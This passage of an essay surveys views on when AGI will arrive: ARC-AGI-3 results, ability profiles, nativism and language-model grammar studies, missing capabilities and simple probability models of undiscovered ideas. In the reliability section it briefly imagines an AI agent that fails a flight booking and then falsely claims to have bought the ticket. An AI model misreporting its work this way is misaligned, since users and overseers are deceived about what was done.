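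The test is also narrower than the theory behind it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency only by the number of actions a player takes in a new game. This leaves out the model's training, while Chollet's original measure includes all prior knowledge and experience. Astra can learn a small game in very few moves, but that doesn't show it could have become so capable from anything close to a human amount of experience.

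Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. An EconoTimes report on the two scores (October 2026) notes that they don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. These doubts are reasonable, but they concern real-world work rather than test performance. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gave weak results on the first two ARC tests as its first reason for a long timeline. Anyone who relied on that reason should now adopt an earlier date or say what other evidence supports their current one.

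### A profile of separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built on a century of test results.

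| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

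A date seems easy to derive from these scores. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would reach 95% in September 2028. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, forecasts a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

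The table gives some reason to doubt the straight line. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it had not improved on GPT-4. A model with no long-term memory storage could not score above 90%. Long context windows let a model use more text at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that will not scale to tasks needing weeks of accumulated experience. The state that the ARC adapter preserves looks like the same kind of workaround. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models, so it does not show whether newer ones have closed the gap.

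Adding up the ability scores is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever its total. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Taken literally, the comparison suggests multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them, which would give both models zero. Someone who adds the scores will think AI was more than halfway to AGI in 2025, while someone who multiplies them will expect AGI only after memory is solved, at a date that depends on how hard they think that problem is.

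Agreeing on this definition has not brought people's expectations together. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of short timelines, is a co-author alongside Khoja.

### Prediction and planning in a model of the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks intelligence depends on the ability to predict what will happen in the world and plan accordingly. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that learns a "world model", largely by watching. The model would predict the next state of a scene in an abstract form, ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf. To act, the system would try out sequences of actions in the model and choose the one whose predicted outcome best met its objectives.

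LeCun thinks language models cannot develop this kind of intelligence, partly because text contains so little of what an infant learns by looking. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If each word has a chance *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* words avoids such errors with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, that is 37%. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake looks weak now that models check and correct their own reasoning.

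On this view, progress would mean a machine that understands how objects behave and can plan an unfamiliar physical task. Better results in mathematics would hardly count. By contrast, in the ability profile, Hendrycks and colleagues cover intuitive physics with one video task, a small part of the 10% for vision.

ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact shorthand and used these symbolic world models to play. This result weakens the claim that systems built on language models cannot model an environment and plan in it. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world, because the games are small and turn-based.

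LeCun rejects the leading method but has not always put human-level AI very far off. In October 2024 he said it would take years, if not a decade, to get his own proposal working. That range overlaps with many short timelines because he thinks he knows what the replacement is. Someone who shared his criticisms but had no replacement in mind would have reason to choose a much later date.

### Ability as a product of tools and surroundings

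Narayanan and Kapoor do not look for intelligence inside a single system, because they credit human ability to tools, knowledge and institutions more than to biology. In *AI as Normal Technology* they point out that people today differ little in biology from people thousands of years ago, yet have vastly more control over their surroundings. They therefore prefer to talk about power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. On this view, whether an AI can do nearly all cognitive work depends on what data it can get, what people allow it to do and what equipment its human competitors have, as well as on its design.

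This makes AGI harder to reach, and the standard rises as people gain better tools. Laboratory progress alone is also not enough to meet it. According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be evidence that AI can cope with new surroundings without years of product development.

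The same view leads the two to decline to give dates. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say that scenarios for particular years make sense only within their opponents' worldview, because human and political choices can lead to radically different futures.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent quantity

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They call it incoherent because intelligence, especially across species, is not well defined or measurable on a single scale. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size could mean height, weight or volume, and a long thin snake is hard to rank, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart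 was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

Alexander is right that large differences in intelligence can be recognized without an exact scale. If one mind does better than another at virtually every cognitive task, it is more intelligent on any sensible weighting of those tasks. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a coherent comparison of this kind. But his reply does not justify drawing intelligence as a curve. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it has no linear ordering. Forecasters instead extrapolate a particular measure, such as time horizon or the speed of research, and they need a separate argument that it tracks the abilities they care about.

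Narayanan and Kapoor base the charge of impossibility on their belief that, in many fields, chance limits performance and trained people are already close to that limit. They think chess is unusual in letting a machine far surpass people through sheer computation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

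Alexander grants that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. He compares this to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that 25 miles an hour must be the speed of light. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when researchers identified superforecasters and then with better ways of combining many people's predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these improvements support their view, since people made them with better methods and would also gain from AI. They accept that the limit can move as data and training improve.

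Both sides therefore expect performance to rise, but they disagree about whether AI alone would far outperform people who use AI. Controlled contests in forecasting and persuasion could test this. The result would affect forecasts of AGI only indirectly, since AGI only has to match skilled people. It matters more for forecasts that assume progress will accelerate rapidly once AI takes over research. But even AI researchers no better than the best humans could speed up research by being faster and far more numerous, if a shortage of labour is what limits it.

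## Whether minds need built-in structure, and why that bears on timelines

Chollet's measure of intelligence lowers a system's score for knowledge it had before it began to learn. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries about how much is built into the human mind. Nativists think minds need a lot of built-in structure for particular domains, such as grammar or the behaviour of physical objects. Empiricists think minds acquire most of that structure through general learning from experience. The argument affects timelines because researchers would have to discover and build any such structure that AI needs, which could take decades. If general learning is sufficient, more data and compute may be enough.

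### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Hardly any influential empiricist has believed that the mind starts as a blank slate, as Buckner (2023) points out in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*. A mind with no structure at all would learn nothing from experience. John Locke and David Hume, the philosophers most closely associated with the blank slate, meant that people are born without ideas. They took it for granted that people are born with faculties such as memory, imagination and reflection, which work on what the senses deliver. Critics nevertheless often accuse empiricists of believing in a blank slate, and AI researchers have sometimes encouraged the accusation. In 2017, for example, DeepMind wrote that a program which taught itself to play Go had started "tabula rasa".

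Nativists accept that people learn most of what they know. Often the built-in part is itself a way of learning. Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, gives the example of taste aversion, in which anyone who falls ill soon after tasting something will avoid that taste for a long time. The mechanism is innate, but it exists to learn one particular kind of fact.

Buckner therefore describes the disagreement as one over how many concepts and learning systems are innate, and how specialised they are. A mechanism that shoots out the tongue only in response to flies is domain-specific, while a memory that can store any experience is domain-general. Most people hold views between the extremes, and some have changed theirs. The linguist Noam Chomsky once proposed an innate "universal grammar" that might have contained hundreds of principles and settings, but since the early 1990s he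 has tried to reduce it to perhaps one operation, which joins pieces of a sentence together. Buckner counts Chollet as a moderate nativist because Chollet assumes only a handful of broad innate concepts, such as object, agent and number.

### Two arguments for built-in structure

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from what children hear. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause: "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child might instead guess that the first "is" in the sentence moves. That rule works for "The man is happy" and for nearly everything else a small child hears, but here it would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in five steps:

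1. The child has to pick one rule from many that fit the sentences heard so far.
2. Those sentences are too few and too ambiguous to rule out the alternatives. By one count, fewer than 0.1% of the sentences that adults address to children distinguish the two question rules, and parents do not explain which sentences are wrong.
3. Children reliably pick the right rule anyway. In one experiment, children between about four and a half and six got such questions right 80% of the time.
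4. It is hard to see how a purely general learner could do this.
5. Children must therefore start with biases specific to language.

Empiricists attack the second and fourth steps. If a child hears 50 million words by the age of five, at about five words to a sentence, 0.1% of those sentences is still 10,000 examples. Other sentences may also show indirectly how English groups its words, and a good general learner could pick that up. Ramsey and Stich's *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism* divides the argument into three versions with increasingly strong conclusions. Showing that a learner needs some bias is much easier than showing that it needs one specific to grammar.

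The second argument comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and concerns what she calls core knowledge. It has a similar form, because it starts from abilities that appear before infants have had much chance to learn them. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, collects examples. Newborns can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and infants can keep track of objects. Spelke adds that abstract notions like "object" or "place" are hard to build up by associating one sensation with another. She concludes that infants begin with a few specialised systems, on which later learning builds. She lists six:

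- objects and how they move
- agents and their intentions
- social beings and how they engage with one another
- approximate number
- the geometry people use to find their way
- the geometry they use to recognise things

Spelke doubts that there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which one to use.

### From children to machines

Marcus carries the argument over to AI by writing cognition as a function of four things:

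cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a debate with Yann LeCun at New York University in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten things that AI should probably start with, including representations of objects, a notion of causality and a capacity for cost-benefit analysis. By Marcus's account, LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

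Marcus found support in DeepMind's own Go programs. The programmers had supplied the rules and the board's layout. They had also built in tree search, which looks ahead through moves and replies, and convolution, which lets a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari games had much less built in, and Marcus suspected, without direct evidence, that it would have failed at Go. He concluded that the Go programs showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

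Marcus was right that these programs were not blank slates. But convolution and tree search are fairly general tools, and engineers already had both, so the example gives little reason to expect a long delay. He made a stronger point when he noted that people quickly learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, whereas DeepMind's programmers had to write the rules in. That contrast no longer holds for AI in general, because GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by playing them. Unless OpenAI gave it special machinery for such games, it acquired this ability in training.

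Brenden Lake and colleagues took a position between the two in 2017. According to Buckner, they wanted AI to have "start-up software" that included parts of Spelke's core knowledge, but they left open whether children are born with that knowledge or learn it very early. This matters for AI because if infants can learn it from a few months of experience, a machine might learn it too, and nobody would have to program it in.

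### Language models and the words a child hears

Language models offer a test of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because they learn grammar without any obvious built-in bias towards it. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) argues that the models' success undermines strong claims for the innateness of language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) replied to an earlier version of that paper. It argues that people learn to speak from several orders of magnitude less data than the models do, and calls this the central mystery of language learning.

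Yang and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. Large language models typically train on trillions. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion.

This shows that today's models learn far less from each word than children do, but it doesn't explain why. Evolution may have given children a grammar, or it may have given them a better general method of learning. Seeing, acting and talking with people may also help them, although sight can't be essential, since blind children learn to speak. Models also don't need trillions of words for grammar alone. Much of their training text teaches them facts, programming and dozens of languages that a five-year-old hasn't mastered.

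The BabyLM challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, separates learning grammar from learning everything else by limiting teams to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. Its best-known test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence in a pair the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. If another tenfold increase added another five points, a model would match them at around a billion words, which is 20 times a child's exposure rather than 20,000. This estimate is optimistic, because the gains may well shrink.

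The comparison also favours the models, because teams may train them on the same text many times. Bazin and colleagues note that replacing encyclopaedia articles with speech addressed to children had no consistent effect on the scores, although infants have only speech to learn from. They take this as a sign that models and infants learn differently.

BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, whereas Chomsky's argument depends on rare ones. Yang and colleagues therefore built a test around four of the classic cases:

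- **Questions** like the one about the tall man.
- **Islands**, phrases that a question word cannot move out of, as in the faulty "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding**, the rules for which person "herself" can refer to.
- **"Wanna"**, which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The smallest model in the table below was trained without the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules for questions and binding. Random guessing would score 50%. The figures for children come from different kinds of experiment, so the comparison is only rough.

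| Construction | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 52% | 79% | 80%, aged about 4½ to 6 |
| Islands | 68% | 82% | 95% | 78–93%, aged 4 to 5 |
| Binding | 53% | 73% | 78% | 89%, aged 6 |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 92% | 44% | Adult-like judgements by about 4 |

Yang and colleagues stress that every score in the first column is significantly above chance, which they see as a challenge to the claim that such learning requires innate grammar. Putting the removed sentences back did not consistently help, which suggests that the models learn from indirect evidence. But a speaker who got 56% of these questions right would hardly know the rule, and ten times more text did not raise the score. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such experiments neither refute the argument nor prove that universal grammar is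 necessary.

That is a reasonable verdict on children. For AI, it matters more that the difficulty almost disappears with enough training. GPT-2's low score on "wanna" probably reflects how rarely the word appears in writing, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test. Companies can train models on trillions of words, and at that scale the models seem to learn grammar without whatever children need to learn it from 50 million.

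### Languages no human could learn

Another of Chomsky's objections, which more data would not answer, is that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an artificial one that breaks patterns common to all human languages, for instance by making grammar depend on counting words. If models learn such languages just as easily, they cannot explain why human languages have the form they do.

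Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, which proved harder to learn. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, took such results as evidence that models share some of the human preference for natural languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes this, arguing that models often learn real and impossible languages equally well, and that the hard ones are simply more complex or random. The hardest language in the 2024 experiment was made of randomly shuffled words, so it had no structure to learn.

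Experiments with several languages have mostly favoured Chomsky. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found no overall separation between real and impossible languages when it compared across language families. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that each real language behaved much like its own impossible variants. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) points the other way, with GPT-2 small reaching a loss of 0.83 on natural language, against 1.63 and 1.81 on two impossible languages. Its training runs were very short and used a single dataset, so this result should count for less than the comparisons across languages.

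Even if Chomsky is right, this has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. An AI that learns backwards English as easily as ordinary English would be a poor model of how children learn language, but it could still do a programmer's job.

### Whether built-in structure would delay AGI

The philosopher Robert Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, separates two questions that are often conflated: whether human-level AI is possible without domain-specific structure at the start, and whether adding such structure is the most practical way to get there. He thinks human-level AI is clearly possible without that structure. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies to learners with little data, and AI often has far more. Evolution is also a counterexample, since it began with no minds and produced ours. On the practical question, he sees a trade-off but thinks the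 past decade favours general methods, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict.

Marcus had already called the argument from evolution one of the weakest he had heard. He wrote that if evolution counts as learning, the word covers everything that either side believes in. In his view, evolution produces built-in knowledge and does not replace it. He is right about the word, but a forecast depends only on whether training can produce the same knowledge, and how much computation that would take. Cotra estimates that evolution's search took vastly more computation than a human lifetime does, so someone who thinks AI must repeat all of it has reason to expect a long wait. But a model trained on human writing doesn't start where evolution did, because it learns from text by people whose minds evolution had already shaped. It is uncertain how much of that built-in structure a model can recover from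 the text.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has pointed out that evolution can pass on only a limited amount of structure, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, worth two bits each, or 6 billion bits in total. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need

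10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes can therefore carry only compact rules for growing a brain. Zador believes that animals owe most of their abilities to such rules, and he would like AI researchers to look for similar ones. His calculation also suggests that the missing structure, if there is any, would fit into about 750 megabytes, much less than a large language model takes up. Adding it could be quick, but finding it might not be, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

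Yang and colleagues' last experiment illustrates the difference. They gave small models three biases that earlier researchers had proposed. One came from training on nested brackets before any English, another from steering the model's attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the third from a short memory that lengthened during training. Adding them took only one research project. Two of the three clearly improved the models' general grammar, but none gave consistent gains on the rare constructions that nativists think children need innate help to learn.

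Someone who believes that AI needs built-in structure must therefore also estimate how many pieces are missing and whether researchers can look for them at the same time. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding any given piece they are working on.

| What is missing | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing that training cannot supply | None |
| One piece | 3 years |
| Ten pieces, with work on all of them at once | 12 years |
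| Ten pieces, each of which depends on the one before | 43 years |

Marcus's list has ten items, though he never claimed that they would have to come one after another. Three of the rows are based on the assumption that nativism is correct, yet their dates differ by forty years.

People's views don't follow a simple pattern either. Marcus fits the expected one, as a nativist who doubts short timelines. But LeCun and Sutton want very little built into AI, and they also reject language models as the route to human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize tools and accumulated knowledge, which is far from nativism, yet their view implies a very late date for AGI. Chollet leans towards nativism but was ready to count quick gains on ARC-AGI-3 as real progress.

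Benson-Tilsen's position shows how an empiricist could forecast a late date for AGI. He thinks a mind requires ideas that no one has discovered yet. Those ideas could belong to a completely general method of learning, one that gets as much from 50 million words as a child does, rather than to a particular domain such as grammar or objects. An empiricist who thinks that method is still missing and hard to find has as much reason to expect a long timeline as any nativist.

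## How hard the missing capabilities are thought to be

People with short and long timelines largely agree on what AI still lacks. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel set out his forecasts in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel seriously disagreed on only one point. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028. Besides learning on the job, the missing capabilities forecasters mention most often are reliability over long tasks, research judgement, learning from few examples, and physical skill.

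### Learning on the job

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, and he couldn't teach them to do better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. A model picks up his preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends.

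Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection, and the text of the current session to working memory, in Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). Patel gave figures for one model. It stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token it reads in training, while each token in the current session takes up 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy added that people seem to move the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and that language models do nothing similar.

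Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel, called this a difference of degree. People notice whether something went well and adjust, and AI could do the same through reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but both are improving. Kokotajlo instead expects AI to speed up research so much that an invention that seems due in 2032 arrives in 2028. His date for this ability therefore depends on when he expects AI to automate research.

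Researchers have made early progress on the problem. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a 2025 MIT experiment in which a small model wrote its own training notes and used them to update its weights. The model solved none of a set of test puzzles before the update and over 70% afterwards. Google researchers have proposed a "sleep" phase much like the step Karpathy found missing, as DonanımHaber reports in *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. The model stops taking in new material and stores what it has learned in small added modules, which helps keep it from forgetting older knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable", though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

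None of this has reached the main products. Mint notes that companies still freeze a model's weights before releasing it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, Patel said companies would probably release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but that the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years.

### Reliability over long tasks

An AI can do a task well on average and still fail in ways that no competent person would. The joint statement in Asterisk gives the example of a human travel agent, who might book an inconvenient flight to Paris but would never book one to London instead. An AI might get lost on the booking website and then claim to have bought the ticket. Narayanan and Kapoor think such flaws will probably last much longer than their opponents expect.

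Patel's essay explains why it is hard to train AI to do long computer tasks. If a task takes two hours, the AI has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each result takes a lot of computation. Companies also have no record of people using computers comparable to the text on the internet. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts.

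The best evidence on reliability comes from OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own research. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If that share already held in March, when agents succeeded at 13% of such tasks, they were completing fewer than 7% without help. People given a day's work also need some guidance, but OpenAI published no comparable figure for them. Its researchers evidently find the agents worth correcting. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, although running time is a poor measure of useful work.

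### Research judgement

Karpathy had just written a small, complete version of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code and found coding agents of little use. They handled routine parts well but kept trying to restore a standard component he had deliberately replaced. He concluded that models are not very good at writing code that nobody has written before, which improving AI requires, and gave this as a reason his timeline is longer than some others. In the essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI.

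In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) points out that this claim rests on the company's own metrics. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is a system that could choose its own research questions. OpenAI's staff still decide which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

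This is consistent with Karpathy's view but doesn't establish it. A plan takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. Karpathy also ran his trial a year ago, with weaker models.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Karpathy blames part of the problem on reinforcement learning. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. A person would make far fewer attempts and think about which steps had helped.

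Greenblatt expects companies to get around this weakness with artificial practice tasks, far more data, and millions of copies that share what one model learns. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as much from each operation as a person does would therefore be vastly superhuman, so AGI does not require human-level learning efficiency.

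### Physical skill and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, explains this by evolution. Natural selection has had much longer to refine sight and movement, which were vital to survival, than abstract reasoning, which is recent. The refined skills also vary little from person to person, which makes them look easy. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over software engineering and the reasoning parts of research before the work of plumbers, mechanics or surgeons.

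On its own, this would not delay AGI, which only has to do cognitive work. But Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, applies the paradox to office work too. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the remaining work, so that automating all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains now doing it. He assumes that in 20 years a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations and the world will spend $10 trillion a year:

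3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³ / (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second.

If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about ten times the capacity of all human brains. This calculation is one of his reasons for a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. He still gives a 30% chance that it will happen within ten years.

Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He says nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Narayanan thinks robotics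 could have a similar breakthrough at any time. He also doubts that reasoning is easy for AI in fields like law, where nobody can check millions of arguments automatically.

Erdil's prediction about software has held up well so far, but plentiful training data could explain that without an appeal to evolution. If Narayanan is right, the paradox is not a reason to expect AGI late or to expect research to be easy to automate.

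### Trends and counts

Some forecasters estimate the remaining time from how quickly earlier gaps closed. Patel chose 2028 for the tax test because he thought AI in 2025 was about as good at using computers as GPT-2 was at using language, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. Karpathy arrived at a decade by averaging over about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. Erdil objects that nobody knows which trend to extrapolate, since no benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over. Extrapolation also assumes that the remaining problems resemble the solved ones.

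Other forecasters count the ideas that are still missing and ask how often the field finds one. Karpathy remembers two or three "seismic shifts" in about 15 years, or roughly one every six years. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski counted two big changes in four years. Suppose that useful ideas arrive at random, one every four years on average, and that each solves one problem. The chance of getting at least *k* of them within *t* years is

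*P* = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!), where *m* = *t*/4.

For five years, *m* is 1.25. If only one idea is missing, the chance of finding it within five years is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 71%. The table gives the chance of finding all the missing ideas in that time, with Demski's and Karpathy's rates for comparison.

| Ideas missing | One every 2 years | One every 4 years | One every 6 years | Median wait at one every 4 years |
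|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 71% | 57% | 3 years |
| 2 | 71% | 36% | 20% | 7 years |
| 3 | 46% | 13% | 5% | 11 years |
| 4 | 24% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 15 years |
| 5 | 11% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 19 years |

Someone who believes that five ideas are missing and then sees one found should raise their estimate of the chance of AGI within five years from 0.9% to 3.8%, which is about four times higher but still very low. The assumed number of missing ideas affects the estimate more than the assumed pace of discovery. With five ideas missing, the chance is only 11% even at the fastest pace in the table, while with one missing it is 57% at the slowest.

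But the count depends partly on how people divide up the problems. Learning on the job and learning from few examples may be a single problem, and an AI that could do both might also correct its own mistakes and develop better judgement. Physical skill doesn't belong on the list if AGI only has to do cognitive work. A forecaster who merged the five items into one could raise their forecast from 0.9% to 71% without any new evidence.

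The model also assumes that the problems are solved one at a time. If separate teams worked on the five problems in parallel, and each problem took four years on average, the chance of solving them all within five years would be about 18%. If AI speeds up research as Kokotajlo expects, the pace will not stay constant.

### Overtaken lists and unlisted problems

Lists of what AI cannot do have often gone out of date. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Later developments overturned this prediction, according to Epoch AI, and the switch to generative AI overturned a newer one. In October 2025 Karpathy still preferred autocomplete to agents for most of his own code, but within a year OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once. ARC-AGI-3, the test made up of unfamiliar games, remained a challenge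 for AI for six months.

These cases are a reason to distrust long lists, but they include only predictions that failed. Some expected breakthroughs have also failed to arrive. From about 2013, many researchers hoped that mastering video games would lead to general agents, which Karpathy calls a misstep that took up several years. His own project at OpenAI tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but the agent's random key presses earned rewards too rarely for it to learn. It first needed the broad knowledge that language models later supplied.

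An attendee at the debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared their exchange to whack-a-mole. One person names a shortcoming, the other suggests a fix, and after enough rounds both should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Demski accepted that many such shortcomings may exist but answered that researchers can keep trying.

The random-arrival model can account for hidden problems. If half of all solutions reveal a new problem, only half of the ideas shorten the list, and the average wait for an idea that shortens it doubles to eight years. Someone who thinks one idea is missing should lower their five-year estimate from 71% to 46%. If every solution revealed a new problem, AGI would never arrive, and no amount of progress could change the forecast. A sceptic who replaces each solved item with a new one is close to that position unless they can say what a finished list would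 look like.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), by the business professor Ethan Mollick, is a recent example of how the capabilities AI lacks are becoming harder to list. Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a games console. The model worked out how to control the keyboard without public instructions and wrote six games for it. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he calls the model "almost" AGI. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he says these weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

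## How the expected speed of economic adoption changes the date

Even if AI met Mollick's definition of AGI tomorrow, most offices would probably work next year much as they do now. The date when a capability exists is different from the date when it changes the economy. Expectations about the speed of adoption normally affect only the second date. They change a forecast of AGI only if the event being forecast includes deployment, as a jump in economic growth does, or if nobody can build AGI without first learning from deployment. Someone who thinks neither condition holds can expect firms to take forty years to adopt AI and still expect AGI in 2028.

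### Forecasts of growth

In the podcast debate *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI at the time, estimated when economic growth in the United States, or perhaps the whole world, would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

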